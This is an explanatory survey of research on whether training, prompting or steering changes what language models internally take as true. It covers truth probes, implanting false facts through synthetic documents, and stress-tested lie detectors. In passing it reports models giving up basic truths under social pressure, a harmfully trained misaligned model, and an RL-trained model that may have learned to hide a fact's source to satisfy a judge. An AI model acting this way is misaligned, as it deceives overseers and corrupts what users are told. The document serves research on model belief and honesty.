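# How deeply training changes what language models take to be true

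## What it means for a model to take something as true

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word or piece of a word at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. People can make a model assert falsehoods by instructing it to, showing it examples, interfering with its internal calculations or training it further. Any of these methods may change only what the model writes, or may also change what it relies on when it reasons and what its internal states mark as true. Researchers call this deeper change internalization and study how far each method produces it.

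Two studies illustrate the question. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, including Charles Darwin in 1882. A model in that role denies all knowledge of DNA and will assert that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 40,000 invented documents about a world in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F, 100 degrees hotter than in reality.

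Both models assert something false. Without the instruction to be Darwin, though, the same program will explain that physicists gave up the aether long ago. The cake model makes its false claim without any such instruction, because something in the program itself is different. Explaining that difference requires a rough picture of how these programs work.

### Weights, activations and how to change them

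A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns text into a prediction. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which both teams used for their main experiments, has about 70 billion weights. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer computes something from the lists, using information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to them. The running list that each layer reads from and adds to is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

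The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, and they differ from text to text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Whatever the model knows about cakes is therefore stored in the weights, and it appears in the activations when the model processes a text about cakes.

Developers set a model's weights in stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue any kind of text but is not yet an assistant. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how a developer could still get conversation from such a model by placing the user's question inside a script in which a human talks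 to a knowledgeable AI.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material for a particular purpose. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example inputs paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method used to make the cake model, returns to plain next-token prediction, but on machine-written documents that all treat the chosen claim as true.

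Adjusting 70 billion weights takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Where the model has a table of weights W, it now computes with W + sBA, where B and A are two thin tables and s is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W is 8,192 numbers on each side, or about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, which Sturgeon and colleagues used to fine-tune their characters, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, and together they hold about one million numbers. Researchers can remove the addition later, but while it is in place the model runs on altered weights, as it would after any other fine-tuning.

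Prompting puts instructions into the text the model reads, often in a system prompt the user never sees, and does not change the weights. In-context learning (ICL) puts examples in that text instead. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied up to 32 questions and answers about a person's life, without naming the person, to elicit that character. Steering also works without training. A researcher adds a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream while the model runs, which shifts the model's behaviour for as long as the numbers are being added.

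Prompts, examples and steering all change a model's activations, so any of them could in principle change what the model represents as true for as long as it lasts. Training can alter the weights and still teach little more than a manner of speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to play Darwin, using 300 questions answered in character, but nothing about the procedure guarantees that the model takes the aether to be real rather than only saying so as part of the role. A change in the weights means that the effect can outlast the conversation, but it doesn't establish how deep the effect goes.

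Most of the training experiments are narrow, meaning that their data cover a single fact, a single character or a single kind of bad advice, and contain nothing aimed at the rest of the model's behaviour. Training on such data can still have much wider effects.

### Saying, defending and encoding

A tester can find out what a model says is true by asking it. Testing what the model defends and reasons from takes more effort. The tester can object to a claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and see whether the model stands by it, or set a task that depends on the claim without mentioning it. For example, if the claim is about how hot a bakery's ovens run, the task could be to estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. To find out what the model's activations encode as true, researchers use truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones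 using only the activations.

A model can use a claim in related tasks without holding to it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues often saw this in models given a persuasive prompt for a false claim. Models also give up things they plainly know. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested two generations of models, eight in each, by trying to talk them out of five basic truths, including 2 + 2 = 4. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the tester had established that the two of them were friends and that friendship requires trust. Newer models held out longer but still gave way in some conversations. The conversations didn't change the models' weights, so in a new conversation a model would again start out treating Madrid as the capital. The team draws no conclusion about what the models represent internally.

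If a model can be argued out of a fact about Madrid, then arguing it out of an implanted claim about cakes does not show that the training failed. The implanted claim should be compared with the model's ordinary knowledge under the same pressure. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth in this way, as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining.

Internalization comes in degrees. A claim can pass some of these tests and fail others, and it can pass any one of them partly, holding up in six conversations out of ten or moving a third of the way from "false" to "true" on a probe's scale. Human belief has similar cases. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He calls these "in-between" cases, where it is neither quite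 right to say that someone has the belief nor quite right to deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" well before understanding it, and who for a while half believes it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) proposes a similar approach to language models, treating belief as something that varies along several continuous dimensions instead of as a yes or a no.

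Different measures of how deeply a model holds a belief can produce different rankings. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters into Llama from written descriptions, the models defended the characters' false beliefs 62% of the time. A model that harmful training had made broadly misaligned defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. Yet on a probe scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the characters' beliefs rose by only 0.12, while the misaligned model's falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The comparison is rough, since the claims differed and the characters still had their prompts during the test. One plausible reason for the reversal is that training in character rewards staying in character, so a model trained as Darwin may defend the aether simply because it is playing the part well. The opposite could also happen if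 training shifts what a model encodes but an older habit of deferring to the user makes it abandon a claim at the first objection.

What it takes for a model to believe something also depends on the claim. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a proposition is from how central it is, meaning how many other beliefs would have to change if it turned out false. Beliefs about oven temperatures are fairly peripheral, but a model that really believed the aether exists would have to revise much of twentieth-century physics or accept a contradiction.

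### Whether a model can believe anything

Philosophers disagree about what belief is, even in people. On the representational view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone who believes a proposition has an internal representation of it that is available for inference and planning. On this view, a probe's reading is relevant evidence but is not enough by itself, because a representation that never enters into reasoning would not count as a belief. Interpretationists look instead to patterns of behaviour.

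Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the best-known version. He describes predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, which means working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense. In response to the worry that this counts too many things as believers, he excludes a lectern, because crediting it with the desire to stay where it is predicts nothing we did not already know. He also accepts that in some cases, such as self-deception, there is no fact of the matter about exactly what a person believes.

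Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, for instance patients who might have chronic kidney disease, and put 16 differently framed questions about each case: probabilities, yes-or-no decisions, bets. Then they asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision their model is

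logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

with a and b fixed for each question. If a model's answers do not hang together, no value of z will predict some of them from the others. For the most capable models it worked well. Predictions put the unseen answers in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder do not claim that predictability is what belief consists in, but they show that crediting a strong model with a belief can do real predictive work.

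Darwin is a harder case because two attributions predict equally well. Belief in the aether predicts the answers while the role lasts, and belief in modern physics predicts them once it ends. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed using the ordinary vocabulary of belief for the character without ascribing human characteristics to the model, much as we talk about what Hamlet believes without meaning the actor. Berger and Dung (2026) point out in *Mask or Mind?* that theorists mean quite different things by role-play. Some hold that there are only characters, with no actor underneath. Others hold that fine-tuning picks out one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that pretraining has taught the model to simulate, and leave open whether the model has any beliefs of its own. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,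 attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread of a conversation, not to the model in the abstract. The cake model raises the same puzzle less obviously, since its belief in 450°F might belong to the assistant character alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's predictive test but finds it hard to apply because a change of context easily changes what a model believes, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to role-play.

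Another argument concerns what beliefs are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining that you are head chef of a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world. But they argue that in a pretrained model those states serve only to get the next token right. A simpler, inaccurate picture of the world would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. On this view, the states are not beliefs, because being false does not in itself make them defective. Fine-tuning can change this. When raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and these states may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues doubt this somewhat, because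 raters reward what they take to be true, which may be false.

On this account, it is not obvious whether the cake model has a defective belief about 450°F or no belief at all. The model started out as a fine-tuned assistant, so it may have had beliefs in the account's sense. But the training that introduced the 450°F figure rewarded only the prediction of documents that their makers knew to be false.

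Shanahan (2022) gave a reason to doubt that fine-tuning makes such a difference, arguing that a model fine-tuned on human feedback is still a model of how words are distributed in human language, only slightly perturbed. A simple question-answering system built on it has no beliefs "properly speaking", because it has nothing outside the text against which to check its words. Some readers took this to mean that language models cannot have beliefs, but Shanahan rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He is concerned with when the word "belief" is apt. A simple chatbot asked whether the pot over there is full cannot go and look. A system that takes in images, fetches web pages or controls a robot comes closer to the setting in which people learned to speak of belief. Llama 3.3 70B takes in only text, so it remains far from that setting.

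Measurement doesn't require settling this dispute. Here, a model's "belief" is shorthand for what it represents as true, uses in reasoning and defends when challenged, with no claim about consciousness or human-like belief. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in much the same way. "Internalization" is how much an intervention changes belief in this sense, beyond changing what the model says.

The answer matters for safety because developers use fine-tuning to make models honest and harmless. If that training changes only the replies, a clever prompt, a persistent user or later training on something else might bring the old behaviour back, because everything beneath the replies is still there. If training reaches deeper, its effects may be harder to remove, including those of harmful training. Slocum and colleagues see implanted facts as a possible safety tool, but only if models treat them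 as genuine knowledge. Lie detection also depends on the answer. A detector that reads activations looks for a mismatch between what a model outputs and what it encodes, and training that changed both together would leave no mismatch to detect.

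## How belief is measured, by probes and by behaviour

Researchers train a truth probe on statements they already know to be true or false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed in 2024 that a very simple probe works for large models, because the activations for true and false statements differ along roughly a single direction. They used short, uncontroversial statements on topics such as where cities are and what Spanish words mean in English. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on this data. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and tested it on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

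### From activations to a score

Let h be the list of activations at one layer and one token. In Llama 3.3 70B it has 8,192 entries. The probe consists of an equally long list of weights, w, and a constant, b. It gives the statement a score

s = w · h + b,

where w · h means multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of h and adding up the products. The score rises when the activations move in the direction of w and stays the same when they move at right angles to it.

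Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It treats the score as the log-odds that the statement is true, so the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 means the probability p that a statement is true is 50%, and a score of 2 means it is about 88%. Each true statement in the training set adds −log p to the loss, and each false one adds −log(1 − p), so confident mistakes add the most. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss plus a penalty on large weights.

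Sturgeon and colleagues had 1,600 statements, half of them true, and 8,192 numbers for each. With so many numbers, some choice of w would separate the statements perfectly even if someone had labelled them at random. The penalty reduces this overfitting, but the main test of a probe is whether it works on new kinds of statement. The team therefore compared layers by fitting a probe on all but one of the datasets and testing it on the one left out. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

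Probe results depend a good deal on the choice of layer. Plain statements gave usable probes across a broad band of layers. In the chat format that people normally use, the AUROC for Llama was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance between layers 24 and 30. Sturgeon and colleagues justify using layer 56 on these grounds, but they also report results from layer 30. For characters trained from written descriptions, false beliefs rose by 0.12 at layer 30 and 0.20 at layer 56, relative to matched falsehoods the characters would have rejected.

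The token is easier to choose because a model processes text from left to right, so only the activations at the end of a statement can reflect all of it. Both teams use the final token, but Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's turn of a chat, while Slocum and colleagues put it in the model's turn. When Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's turn, their results hardly changed.

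The teams also summarize scores differently. Slocum and colleagues count a success only when the probe classifies the implanted claim as true and the corresponding real fact as false. This test can miss a claim that has moved only part of the way toward being classified as true. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to measure such partial movement, which requires a scale.

### Putting scores on a common scale

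Raw scores are hard to compare, even between two prompts given to the same model. When Sturgeon and colleagues told Llama to play a historical figure, the average raw score fell for every category of statement, including a drop of 2.38 for simple facts that hold in any era. The prompt probably shifted the whole scale, since playing Darwin is unlikely to make a model doubt everything.

To correct for such shifts, the team measures where ordinary false and true statements lie for each model and expresses every other score relative to them:

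calibrated score = (s − mean false) / (mean true − mean false).

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. A claim's calibrated lift is its calibrated score after an intervention minus its calibrated score before.

In an invented example, false statements average −2 before training, true ones average 3, and a claim about the aether scores −1.5. The claim's calibrated score is (−1.5 + 2) / 5 = 0.10. After training, the averages are −1 and 4 and the claim scores 0.9, so its calibrated score is (0.9 + 1) / 5 = 0.38. The lift is the difference, 0.28. The claim's raw score rose by 2.4, but both averages rose by 1.0, so only the remaining 1.4 counts towards the lift.

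Even after this lift, the claim is closer to the average falsehood than to the average truth. The lift of 0.28 is an average over many claims. It does not mean that the model is 28% convinced, and it could come from a few claims that moved all the way and many that did not move at all.

Calibration cannot show whether a rise in scores is specific to the beliefs under study. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote two sets of statements for each character: 120 false statements that the person would have accepted, and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected. If scores for both sets rise together, the intervention has probably raised scores for falsehoods in general rather than given the model that person's view of the world.

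### When training moves the truth direction

Fine-tuning changes the weights that turn text into activations, so the model may afterwards encode the difference between true and false in a new direction. The cosine between the weights of a probe trained before fine-tuning and one trained after it measures how far that direction has rotated. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.97 after supervised fine-tuning on a character and 0.58 after harmful training, though they measured the two at different layers.

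Researchers have to choose between a frozen probe, which they train on the original model and apply unchanged to the altered one, and a native probe, which they retrain on the altered model. Both can mislead. To illustrate the problem with a frozen probe, suppose that activations had only two entries. Before training, true statements average (5, 0) and false ones (−5, 0), so the probe uses only the first entry. After training, true statements average (3, 4) and false ones (−3, −4). The two averages are still equally far apart, but the frozen probe still uses only the first entry. On a scale where the average falsehood originally scored 0 and the average truth 1, they now score 0.2 and 0.8. This would make falsehoods look more credible to the model, although only the direction separating them from truths has changed. The frozen probe would also miss any change in a claim's activations that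 affected only the second entry.

A native probe avoids these errors, but the two readings then come from different probes. If training has taught the model some other distinction that lines up with the probe's true and false examples, the new probe may detect that distinction. Resetting 0 and 1 also hides any change that affects all statements alike. If training made every falsehood look somewhat truer, the average falsehood would still score 0 by definition.

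The choice of probe can change the result a great deal. For the characters trained from written descriptions, native probes gave a layer-56 gap of 0.20, while the frozen probe gave only 0.04. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the frozen probe's direction but reset 0 and 1 using the trained model's own averages, they got 0.39. When they removed from the activations the direction that best separates what a character would accept from what it would reject, 61% of the native gap remained. All these readings are positive, so the shift is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Lifts are more useful for ranking interventions measured in the same way than for measuring how strongly a model believes something.

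For harmful training, the frozen probe showed larger increases in score than the native one, and the team takes this as evidence that rotation did not create the effect. The two-number example is a reason for caution, because it shows that rotation alone can raise the scores of falsehoods on a frozen probe. The team's frozen-probe figures are for claims about historical atrocities, and the same measurement for ordinary falsehoods would strengthen the argument.

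### Searching for any sign of disbelief

A standard probe learns a direction from ordinary facts, so it can show that an implanted claim resembles a true statement along that direction, but not that the model treats the two alike in every respect. Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes are a stricter test because they are trained on implanted claims too and can use any direction that distinguishes the false ones.

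For this test, the team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. If no probe of this kind can identify a false claim, the claim is linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, meaning no single direction separates the two, though a more complicated rule might. Only implanted claims of the most plausible kinds escaped detection.

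A model might fail this test and still believe the claim, because the probe might be detecting a trace of how the model learned it. The 20 implanted true facts partly guard against this, since a probe that only detected machine-written training documents would wrongly flag those facts too. But when Slocum and colleagues broke one adversarial probe into interpretable features, they found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. Their invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have been using that. The response to hypothetical scenarios is harder to dismiss, because readers don't take a hypothetical as fact.

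In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. To test whether the model believed those facts or had only learned to act as if they were true, they looked for signs of disbelief with the Jacobian lens. This tool estimates which words the activations in a middle layer make the model more likely to write, even if those words never appear in its output.

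A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it records how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in a middle layer changed slightly. The researchers fit an approximate table J for each layer, multiply it by that layer's activations h, and pass the result through the last step of the model, which turns activations into scores for words. They then measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear in these scores while the model answers. When the original model read a false fact in the tags, these words appeared far more strongly than when it had no fact to read. In the specially trained model, false facts in the tags gave readings about as low as true ones.

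This is evidence against hidden rejection, but it isn't direct evidence of belief, since a model that never evaluates the claim might also produce no falsity words. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted the lens on the original model, so it could become unreliable after training for the same reasons as a frozen probe. Their training also lowered the readings somewhat for false statements outside the tags, so part of the drop may be a general weakening of the signal.

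### Choosing which false facts to test

How hard it is to implant a claim depends on what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues sort their false facts into four classes.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training data end earlier |
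| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the actual events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each claim, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, because the claim alone leaves too much open. For instance, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether the length of the Earth's year has changed too.

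The classes are rough judgements, so Slocum and colleagues also tried to measure plausibility. They gave the original model questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 facts, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's explicit ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

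For events after the cutoff, the team picked real events that were newsworthy and often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The false version was that they had not happened, which the original model often found more plausible than the truth. A high score in this class is therefore weak evidence that training changed the model's belief, unless one subtracts the original model's score.

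### Testing what a model does with a claim

Slocum and colleagues use three kinds of task to test generality, meaning whether a model applies an implanted fact where it is only indirectly relevant. One implanted fact is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018 by a fictional researcher.

A downstream task gives the model practical work, in this case improving a trading algorithm that predicts prices poorly around certain levels. The test is whether the model builds in the invented effect. A question about causal implications concerns something that would follow from the fact. For example, a university committee asks whether finance students should take more courses in cognitive psychology. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from guessed quantities. Here the model estimates the yearly tuition revenue of graduate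 programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether each answer better fits the false world or the real one.

The answers are not always straightforward to judge. In the team's published answers, the model trained on false documents put tuition revenue at about $53 million and added nearly $13 million from research partnerships, which the question had not asked for. A model that had seen the claim only in its prompt estimated $23 million, even though it cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes. A third model, after a failed attempt to edit the fact directly into its weights, gave almost the same figure, $23.4 million, without mentioning the effect. These are single answers, but they show that a model can mention a fact without using it in the calculation. The trading task has a different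 weakness. The testers tell the model that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain levels, which invites the answer they are looking for.

The tests of robustness begin with an ordinary open question about the fact, and then add pressure:

- An adversarial system prompt tells the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles.
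- In a critique, the model reads a passage that takes the implanted fact for granted, learns that another model with false beliefs wrote it, and has to find the error before answering the original question again.
- In a debate, Claude argues against the fact over four turns and points out contradictions.

Researchers also use a comparison test, in which the model reads full descriptions of the false world and the real one and decides which is correct. Slocum and colleagues found this test harder for models to pass than open questions. Their model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that relied on it.

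Sturgeon and colleagues adapted these tests for claims that a model might never make unprompted, by writing the claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it, which researchers call prefilling. The user then objects, and a judge labels the reply as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or being incoherent. The defend rate is the share of conversations in which the reply is labelled as defending the claim. In a separate conversation, the user asks a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim.

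Prefilling lets researchers test every model on the same statements, but it also changes what the follow-up question measures. Slocum and colleagues' model has to bring up the Fibonacci effect without having mentioned it before. A model with a prefilled claim appears to have just asserted it, and might reason from it only to stay consistent with the conversation. Both teams call this generalization, but the test without prefilling gives much better evidence of belief.

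### What a probe may be reading instead of truth

A probe trained on true and false statements could pick up other properties that true statements tend to share. True statements are usually more likely than false ones in ordinary text, and because developers train assistants to give true answers, a true answer is normally also the one that the model's instructions call for.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, an astronomer who follows Ptolemy and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Three models answered every question twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses after filtering. The team wanted to know whether probes from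 earlier work would still rate the assistant's answers as true and the character's as false.

Most probes seemed to manage this when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could then identify the false answers from the prompt alone, since every false answer comes after an instruction to play a character. The team therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. They added three tests in which being true conflicts with another property. In one, earlier examples make the false answer the more likely one. In another, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but is not instructed to say so. In the last, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, if the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer is written as "(13)" and the false answer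 as "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false answers higher than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | False answer more likely | Character believes the false answer | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
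| The same statements as replies in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Chat statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most striking failures are in the last column, where every earlier probe but one scored below chance. The exception often gave reversed readings elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, in the bottom row, partly on questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so in that data the answer that follows instructions is not always the true one. The probe was designed to avoid confusing the two, so it is unsurprising that it passes a test for that confusion. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because they were not in its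 training data. But on another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some other confusion must be causing that failure.

Slocum and colleagues' standard probe most resembles the one in the second row. If a prompt instructs a model to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, an answer of 450°F both follows the prompt and fits the false claim, so a probe that tracks compliance will score it higher whatever the model takes to be true. A high score after prompting is therefore weaker evidence of belief than the same score after training, when the prompt contains no such instruction. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, where they don't answer any instruction, which should reduce this problem. But von Klinski and colleagues point out that the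 model might never have made those statements itself.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might track coherence or likelihood. They did rule out one simple alternative, that the probe measures what a character would say. A separate probe distinguished with 95% accuracy between what a character would accept and what it would reject, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. Even a good truth direction may not stay reliable for long, since other researchers have found that it can drift far during a conversation.

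Information that can be read from a model's activations also isn't necessarily used by the model. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 models represent how well supported a medical claim is. The corpus contains 45,134 claims from public sources, of which 20,611 have evidence graded as high, moderate, low or very low. Linear probes recovered some information about the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 0.72. When asked for the grade directly, the models that gave usable answers were right 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Their answers were almost unrelated to the true grades.

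Tayebi Arasteh's own checks suggest that the activations mostly carry the vocabulary of the claim, from which a probe can guess the grade, rather than unstated knowledge of how strong the evidence is. A simple classifier that uses only the words and letter sequences in a claim, without a language model, reached 0.79, and adding the activations made it worse. Probes trained under two grading systems did no better than chance on a third, and the smallest model gave the best readings. Pushing activations along the grade direction changed how certain the models said they were no more than pushing them in a random direction did.

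The comparison of accuracies is also less impressive than it looks. The probe was right about 47% of the time, but 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 49% of the time. For most claims, the grade also depended on how a trial ranked against others in the same collection. The probe could learn this from examples, but the models had little information about it. The AUROC and the word-based comparison are more informative. Truth probes need the same kind of check, and Sturgeon and colleagues' matched falsehoods partly provide it, since they keep the topic the same while varying what the character would believe.

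### What else can produce the same behaviour

A model may act on a false claim because it is going along with a request. Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this alone by telling an untrained model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well on open questions and on choices between two answers, so those tests cannot separate belief from pretence. It did much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, it gave up plausible false claims much more readily than a model trained on documents did.

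Training can also make a model more likely to bring up a topic without affecting whether it takes the claim to be true. One of the team's implanted facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After a basic version of the training, the model mentioned Relyvrio even when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Some models could also name the implanted topic when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked what true information they had learned, so their answers reflected the topic's salience rather than doubt about the claim. The team reduced the effect by mixing in ordinary web text and starting each invented document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did, which could slightly inflate scores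 on indirect tasks.

Whether a model stands by a claim under pressure may have little to do with that particular claim. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their harmfully trained models defended falsehoods of every kind at high rates, including mundane factual errors, and concluded that the test measured general rigidity. Models that give way too easily present the opposite problem. When Slocum and colleagues had models find a web page contradicting an implanted fact, belief in the fact dropped sharply. But for most kinds of fact, the original model abandoned the truth about as readily when it found a page supporting the false claim, so the drop mainly shows how much weight these models give to an authoritative source.

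Scores also depend on how the judge treats unclear answers. Suppose that out of ten replies, four defend a claim, two retract it and four hedge. Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous replies, which would give 4 out of 6, or 67%. Sturgeon and colleagues keep hedges in the total, which would give 40%. Refusals can distort a comparison in the same way. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the original model declined to answer half the time and the trained models 20% of the time. The published scores cover only the remaining answers.

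A behavioural measure becomes even less trustworthy once someone trains a model to do well on it. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as belief only if it acted on the false fact and never mentioned the prompt as the fact's source. They then used reinforcement learning to reward such responses, with a judge reading both the model's written reasoning and its answer. The scores went up, but the model may simply have learned not to mention where the fact came from. They therefore used the Jacobian lens, which played no part in the reward.

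Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether probes and behaviour agree. For 1,800 statements across their 15 fine-tuned characters, they compared the probe's score with whether the model defended the statement. The models defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, perhaps partly because the scores came from layer 30, where probes did not carry over well to the chat format. In the harmfully trained model, they found no such relationship among statements of the same kind.

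## Changing the context or the activations without training

A truth probe's score for a statement depends partly on the preceding text, even when the model's weights are unchanged. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured this with school science questions. One question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the proposed answer is June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. A probe that tracks truth in context should score the answer lower when these premises come before it.

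On Llama 2 7B, one probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. But an unrelated premise or a string of random characters changed the probe's output about as much as a relevant premise did. Training the probe with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of relevant premises. A probe's output can therefore change because the model has drawn an inference or just because more text precedes the answer.

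In Llama 2 13B, the team also shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction by the distance between the average true and average false statement. They then read the probe on the answer that followed. Shifting a premise towards "false" lowered the probe's reading for answers the premise supported and raised it for answers the premise contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points, compared with 28 points from adding a supporting premise in the smaller model. The direction seems to carry some of a premise's influence, but probably not most of it.

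### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested longer and more natural contexts, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions, then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This stops a probe from succeeding by always treating "yes" or "no" as the true answer. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

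The team gave Gemma each question with each possible answer already filled in, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression trained on the generic questions supplied the truth direction. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

summed over all the questions. Suppose the factual answer to one question scores 2 and the other answer −1, so the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −0.5 and 1.5, the question now subtracts 2. A conversation that lowers every score equally leaves the margin alone, so the measure avoids the shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues had to correct by calibration.

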